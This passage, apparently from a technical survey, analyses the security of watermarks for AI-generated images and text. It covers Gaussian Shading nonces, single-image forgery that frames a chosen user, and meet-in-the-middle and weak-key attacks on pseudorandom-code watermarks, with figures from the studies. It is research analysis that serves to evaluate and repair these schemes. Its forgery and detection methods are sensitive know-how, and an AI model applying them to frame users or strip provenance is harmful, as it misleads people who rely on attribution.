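In their comparison of security guarantees, Lee and Chang also credit Gaussian Shading with hiding the watermark only for a single image, although they accept in the text that fresh nonces should extend the guarantee to many images.

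Some favourable results also omit the search for the right nonce. The ISP RAS program gives its detector the correct key and nonce for each picture, so it measures how well the identifier survives editing, but not how long a provider would need to find the nonce or how many false matches the search would produce.

### Averaging many pictures

If a nonce is reused, an outsider can also learn the sign pattern itself by combining many pictures from the same user. Suppose inversion recovers each sign correctly only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 pictures gets about 98% of the signs right. With fresh nonces, the sign at each position is positive about as often as negative across pictures, so adding more pictures doesn't help.

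Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) tested a related attack in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*. It averages the pixels of 5,000 watermarked images and adds the resulting pattern to another picture. The detector never accepted the altered pictures as carrying Gaussian Shading. Against Tree-Ring, which puts a fixed circular pattern into the noise, the attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, but that detector's false positive rate was 1%, compared with one in a million for Gaussian Shading.

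Fresh nonces could explain the failure against Gaussian Shading, but they aren't the only possible explanation. The signs affect a picture's content and layout in complicated ways, so even a fixed sign pattern might not leave a fixed pattern in the pixels.

### Forgery from a single picture

Fresh nonces don't stop someone from copying a watermark. Müller and colleagues showed in December 2024 that a forger needs only one watermarked picture, without the secret key or the provider's model. The forger uses a different image model to estimate the picture's starting noise. They can then generate a new picture from that noise with another prompt, or alter an existing photograph until its estimated noise resembles that of the watermarked picture.

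The researchers tested the second approach with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the forger's model. The table gives the share of forgeries that the detector both accepted and attributed to the intended victim, out of 100,000 possible users:

| Provider's model | After 20 rounds of changes | After 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 99% | 100% |
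| PixArt-Σ | 72% | 96% |
| FLUX.1 | 26% | 95% |

The extra rounds more than doubled the average squared error in the pixels, so a successful forgery can look noticeably different from the original photograph. The forger can leave faces and text unchanged.

A fresh nonce doesn't prevent forgery because the forger can copy the encrypted signs without decrypting them. In the eight-bit example, any picture whose noise has the signs + + − + + + + − decrypts to 1011 under the first nonce, whoever made it. The provider has that nonce on record, so it finds the match and blames the user with identifier 1011.

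Fresh nonces could still help the provider investigate. If it kept a thumbnail with each nonce, it could see that the suspicious picture was not the one it had made. With a reused nonce, it would have to compare the picture with everything the user had generated under that nonce. But thumbnails take up space and reveal what customers have made.

In their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues tried adding digital signatures to a version of the watermark that anyone can check. They replaced the 256-bit message with 32 bits of user information and a 224-bit signature. A signature is valid only if every bit is right, and forged copies often contain errors. When the forger used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the provider used 2.1, the signature cut the success rate of forgeries made with a new prompt from 88.6% to 36.2%. When both used 2.1, the rate fell only from 94.4% to 83.9%.

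The signature also made genuine pictures harder to trace. After blurring, the detector traced 97.6% of them to the right user without the signature, but only 15.8% with it. At 224 bits, the signature is also unusually short. The paper uses ECDSA, a common scheme whose signatures are twice as long as the signing key, so the key is only 112 bits. The best general attack would find it in about 2^56 steps, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Even a longer signature would cover only the user information and not the picture, so a sufficiently accurate copy of the noise would still pass.

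## Collision searches against pseudorandom-code watermarks

With a pseudorandom error-correcting code, a provider can use fresh randomness for every image and still detect its watermark without searching through old nonces. Christ and Gunn introduced the idea in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (February 2024). Their code expands a few random bits into a long string, called a codeword, which looks random to outsiders, but anyone with the secret key can recognise it even after some of its bits have changed.

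In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024), Gunn, Zhao and Song applied pseudorandom codes to images. Each bit of the codeword sets the sign of one number in the starting noise, as the encrypted bits do in Gaussian Shading. Every image gets a new codeword, but all the codewords can be detected with the same secret key.

Simpler designs trade secrecy against tolerance of errors. In one that Christ and Gunn describe, a PRF calculates each bit from the previous ℓ bits. With ℓ = 20, these ℓ-bit contexts start to repeat after about 1,000 (2^10) codewords, and the detector fails well before 5% of the bits are wrong. The choice of context length in a text watermark involves the same trade-off.

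### Hidden parity checks

The main construction avoids this trade-off by hiding many small relations among the bits. In a toy version, the software draws three random bits, a, b and c, and calculates a six-bit codeword from them. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | a | b | c | a ⊕ b | b ⊕ c | a ⊕ c |
| Codeword if a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

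Positions 1, 2 and 4 always contain an even number of 1s, because a and b each appear twice in their formulas. The same is true of positions 2, 3 and 5, and of positions 1, 3 and 6. Each of these groups is a parity check. If an error changes the bit in position 3, the two checks that include it fail, but the check on positions 1, 2 and 4 still passes. A random string passes each check half the time, so a detector with many checks can easily tell it from a slightly damaged codeword.

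The public key is the list of formulas, which anyone can use to make codewords, and the secret key is the list of checks, which its holder can use to detect them. In the toy version, anyone can read the checks off the formulas. In the image scheme, the checks are much harder to find because there are 16,384 formulas, each combining a random selection from at least 39 bits.

The software also flips a small random share of the codeword's bits. Without this noise, anyone with the public key could use ordinary algebra to test whether a string follows the formulas. Finally, the software XORs the codeword with a fixed random string that belongs to both keys. Otherwise, a string of zeros would pass every check and trigger the detector.

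If each bit is wrong with probability ω, a check on t positions passes with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ω)^t.

When 7.4% of the bits are wrong, a check on three positions passes 81% of the time, and a check on seven passes 66%. Increasing t, the number of positions per check, hides the checks better but makes the watermark more fragile.

Christ and Gunn base the code's secrecy on two assumptions. The first, called learning parity with noise, is that noisy codewords look random even to someone who knows the formulas. The second, called planted XOR, is that the formulas do not reveal that they contain hidden checks.

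### Searching for a check from both ends

Wang, Wang and colleagues published the first attacks on these codes in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (December 2025, revised 2026). LDPC stands for low-density parity-check, meaning that each check covers only a few positions. Their attacker has the public key and wants to recognise watermarked content, which should require the secret key.

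A check on four positions is a set of four formulas whose XOR is zero. There are about 3 × 10^15 ways to choose four formulas out of 16,384, so trying them all would be slow. A meet-in-the-middle search instead divides the formulas into two halves, each with about 34 million pairs. The attacker XORs every pair in the first half and stores the results, then does the same for the second half and looks for matches. A match means that the XOR of all four formulas is zero.

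The toy version shows the same search for checks on three positions. XORing the pairs from the first half gives a ⊕ b, a ⊕ c and b ⊕ c. These match the formulas in positions 4, 6 and 5 respectively, which reveals all three checks.

In general, the longer list has C(n/2, ⌈t/2⌉) entries, where n is the codeword length and ⌈t/2⌉ is half of t, rounded up. This is roughly the square root of the number of possible checks. The search misses any check whose positions don't divide evenly between the halves, which is about five in eight when t is 4. But the image scheme's secret key holds more than 15,000 checks, so the search can still find thousands. The attacker needs only a few, so they can use a small random part of each list.

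For t = 4, Wang and colleagues used 500,000 pairs from each half, or 1.5% of the total. By the reasoning above, this should reveal at least one check for about 73% of keys. They succeeded for 78.9% of the 128 keys they tried.

An attacker who has a few of the secret key's checks can imitate the detector without the rest of the key. For example, applying six checks, each on three positions, to 16 pictures made with the same key gives 96 results. If 7.4% of their bits are wrong, these pictures would pass about 78 times, compared with about 48 for 16 unmarked pictures.

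### Keys with repeated formulas

A second attack exploits a birthday problem in how some software generates its keys. The text version of this software chooses 1% of the formulas at random and makes each of the others by XORing t − 1 formulas from that 1%.

Wang and colleagues consider codewords of up to 2^17 (131,072) bits. At that length, the software starts with 1,311 random formulas. If t is 3, these form 858,705 pairs, and the software draws from them 129,761 times. By the birthday rule, a repeat becomes likely after about 1,100 draws. The finished key should contain about 9,800 pairs of identical formulas, so practically every key is weak.

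Two positions with the same formula hold the same bit before the software adds noise. The fixed random string can make them differ, but the attacker knows the string and can remove it. If 7.4% of the bits are wrong, the two positions still agree 86% of the time, compared with 50% in a random string. The attacker can find identical formulas quickly with a hash table, then count how often their positions agree.

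The image software draws from all the formulas it has made so far, so the range grows as it works. At t = 3, about 99% of its keys are still weak. The risk falls quickly as t rises, and at t = 7 about one key in 830,000 should be weak for text and one in 6.5 billion for images. An attacker would then have to search many providers' keys for a weak one, and a provider whose own key is not weak is not vulnerable to this attack.

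The flaw is in a shortcut that chooses each check from only some of the n positions. Christ and Gunn included it in their overview because it simplified a proof, but warned that it corrected errors less well. Their formal definition chooses each check from all n positions and does not have this flaw.

### How much security is left

A scheme has b bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^b operations. The table gives the estimates by Wang and colleagues, in bits, for image codewords of 2^14 bits and text codewords of 2^17 bits:

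| Scheme | Intended security | Search for checks | Repeated formulas | Third attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, t = 3 | 39 | 22 | 23 | 57 |
| Images, t = 7 | 86 | 45 | 56 | 49 |
| Text, t = 3 | 48 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
| Text, t = 7 | 107 | 52 | 43 | 74 |
| Text, t = 14 | 202 | 100 | 94 | 73 |

The paper's headline figure, detection in 2^22 (about 4 million) operations, applies to t = 3. That setting was never very secure, because each image codeword depends on only 39 random bits, so an attacker could try every combination.

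At t = 7, the search for checks takes just over 2^45 operations, hence the claim that the image scheme offers less than 46 bits of security. At a billion operations a second, the search would take about 11 hours. Each list would need roughly 8 terabytes, which is expensive but not prohibitive.

The third attack targets the code's error tolerance. It limits the text scheme to 75 bits of security for any t, if codewords have at most 2^17 bits. Almost no one could carry out an attack of 2^74 operations, but this level of security is far below the 128 bits that cryptographers usually want.

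The intended figures for text are less meaningful than those for images. Christ and Gunn gave no concrete settings for text, so Wang and colleagues chose settings using the image scheme's formula.

### Tests on generated pictures and text

Wang and colleagues tried both detection attacks on pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and texts from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. For each setting, they generated 128 keys and made 16 pictures or texts with each. The detection and false alarm rates cover only the keys on which the attack worked:

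| Content | Attack | Keys on which it worked | Watermark detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, t = 3 | Search for checks | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| Images, t = 3 | Repeated formulas | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Images, t = 4 | Search for checks | 78.9% | 66% | 4% |
| Images, t = 4 | Repeated formulas | 2.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Text, t = 3 | Search for checks | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| Text, t = 3 | Repeated formulas | 100% | 100% | 0% |
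| Text, t = 4 | Search for checks | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Text, t = 4 | Repeated formulas | 63% | 59% | 10% |

The 63% for repeated formulas in text is close to the 69% that the birthday calculation predicts for these shorter codewords. For images at t = 4, the attack worked on only three keys, so the perfect detection rate means little.

An attacker doesn't need the provider's exact image model. At t = 3, the search for checks detected 95% of watermarks with the encoder from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 61% with the encoder from version 1.5. Both models are close relatives of the target, and the researchers did not report results for unrelated ones.

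Gunn, Zhao and Song had earlier trained a neural network to tell watermarked pictures from ordinary ones, but it failed. Its failure was weak evidence of secrecy, because the network would have had to learn the hidden checks by itself.

The tests cover only t = 3 and t = 4. Gunn, Zhao and Song mostly used t = 3 but suggested t = 7 for cryptographic secrecy. The case against t = 7 rests on the estimate of 2^45 operations.

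### If the provider keeps the formulas private

Both detection attacks start from the public key, but a company that adds all its own watermarks doesn't need to publish one. Publishing it would also let anyone add the watermark to their own content, so a positive result would no longer show who made a picture. Wang and colleagues focus on public keys because they would let many companies add a watermark that only a regulator could detect.

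Keeping the formulas private would not protect the image scheme at t = 3. Christ and Gunn point out that an outsider can test every possible check on a collection of codewords. With 16,384 positions, there are about 7 × 10^11 possible three-position checks, few enough for an ordinary computer to test on several hundred pictures. At t = 7 there are about 6 × 10^25, far too many to test. A private key and a larger t together would therefore protect the scheme much better than the table suggests, at least against these two attacks.

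### Why the proof and the attacks can both be right

Christ and Gunn proved that, if their assumptions hold, no attack whose running time is a fixed power of the codeword length n can do noticeably better than guessing once n is large enough. The result is asymptotic, so it doesn't give the length at which this protection becomes adequate.

The proof also requires t to grow with the logarithm of n. If t stays at 3, the number of possible checks grows only as n³, so an attack whose running time is a fixed power of n succeeds at any length. The proof therefore doesn't cover the image scheme's usual setting.

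Even when t does grow, short codewords can be weak. Suppose t is half the base-2 logarithm of n, as in the suggestion of t = 7 for images. The longer list in the meet-in-the-middle search then grows as follows:

| Codeword length n | t | Entries in the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| 2^14 | 7 | 2^47 |
| 2^20 | 10 | 2^88 |
| 2^28 | 14 | 2^177 |

The first list has about n^3.4 entries and the last about n^6.3. The exponent keeps rising, so the search eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, as the proof requires. Cryptographers call this growth quasipolynomial. An image, however, has room for only the first row. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Christ, Gunn and three others for the fact that existing pseudorandom codes are vulnerable to such attacks.

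An anonymous reviewer pointed out that one of the two assumptions behind a proof in an earlier version of the 2024 paper was false for the settings used there. Christ and Gunn changed the settings to avoid the problem. A separate proof that relies only on learning parity with noise was unaffected.

### Too little room in ordinary text

To watermark text, the software writes each token as a string of bits and uses the codeword to adjust the probability of each bit in turn. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 0.3 probability of being 1. The software raises that probability to 0.6 if the codeword has a 1 in that position and lowers it to zero if the codeword has a 0. The average is still 0.3, and the bit in the text matches the codeword 80% of the time. But if the model's probability is 0.01, the two match only 51% of the time, so the text carries almost no trace of the codeword.

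Wang and colleagues report the first working implementation of this scheme on a real language model. Each text had 1,024 tokens of 18 bits, which makes a codeword of 18,432 bits. With t = 3, the original detector can tolerate errors in about 22% of the bits. It found no watermarks at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2. At 1.4 it found 60% of them, but the model often mixed languages, and at 1.6 and above the text was nearly unreadable. The researchers therefore ran their attacks on text whose quality was too low for a provider to want to publish it.

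The researchers conclude that the scheme is impractical for language models. This is convincing for the detector they used, but its threshold is extremely strict, requiring the number of failed checks to be about 23 standard deviations below the number expected for random text. A threshold of five standard deviations would still wrongly flag only about three random strings in 10 million and would tolerate errors in about 33% of the bits. That might detect watermarks in more readable text, but the researchers didn't test it.

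### Repairs

To prevent repeated formulas, Wang and colleagues propose choosing each check from all n positions and then calculating formulas that satisfy the checks. The software would then match Christ and Gunn's formal definition. Generating a key takes about n³ steps instead of n², but a provider needs to do it only once.

The researchers say that this makes weak keys negligibly rare, but that can't be true at t = 3. If one check covers positions 1, 2 and 4 and another covers 1, 2 and 9, positions 4 and 9 must have the same formula. Among randomly chosen checks on three positions, about eight or nine pairs should share two positions like this, however long the codeword is. At t = 4, such an overlap should affect only about one image key in 370, so the repair works only if t is larger than 3.

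A larger t and longer codewords also slow the search for checks. Wang and colleagues calculate that 128-bit security against this attack requires codewords of about 2^20 bits at t = 15, or 2^32 bits at t = 9. But with t = 15 and 2^20-bit codewords, the original detector would tolerate errors in only about 8% of the bits.

The third attack is harder to prevent, because 128-bit security against it requires a codeword of more than 2^24 bits, whatever the value of t. The researchers take the longest answer to be 2^15 tokens, the limit for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which gives 2^20 bits at a generous 32 bits per token. Newer models may allow longer answers, but even four times as many tokens would give only 2^22 bits. At 18 bits per token, a codeword of 2^24 bits would fill more than 900,000 tokens, and the detector would need most of that text to find the watermark. Images fall even further short, since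 the largest starting noise the researchers considered has 2^16 numbers.

For images, Wang and colleagues also recommend giving up the method that reads a hidden message from the codeword, because it works only when t is small. They also suggest adding more noise. At t = 3, the software flips only 1.8% of the bits, although the code could tolerate errors in about 22%. More noise would slow attacks but leave less tolerance for compression and editing. Alternatively, a provider could accept that outsiders can detect the watermark and design it only to survive changes, which the researchers call promising.

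Other designs avoid sparse checks. *CLUE-MARK* (2024), an image watermark that predates these attacks, relies instead on the hardness of continuous learning with errors. A search for sparse checks does not apply to it directly, but its security at practical sizes needs separate analysis. Newer proposals still use pseudorandom codes, including the watermark that Lee and Chang published in October 2026. Any such design that uses sparse checks needs settings that withstand the attacks described here, even if its proof is correct.
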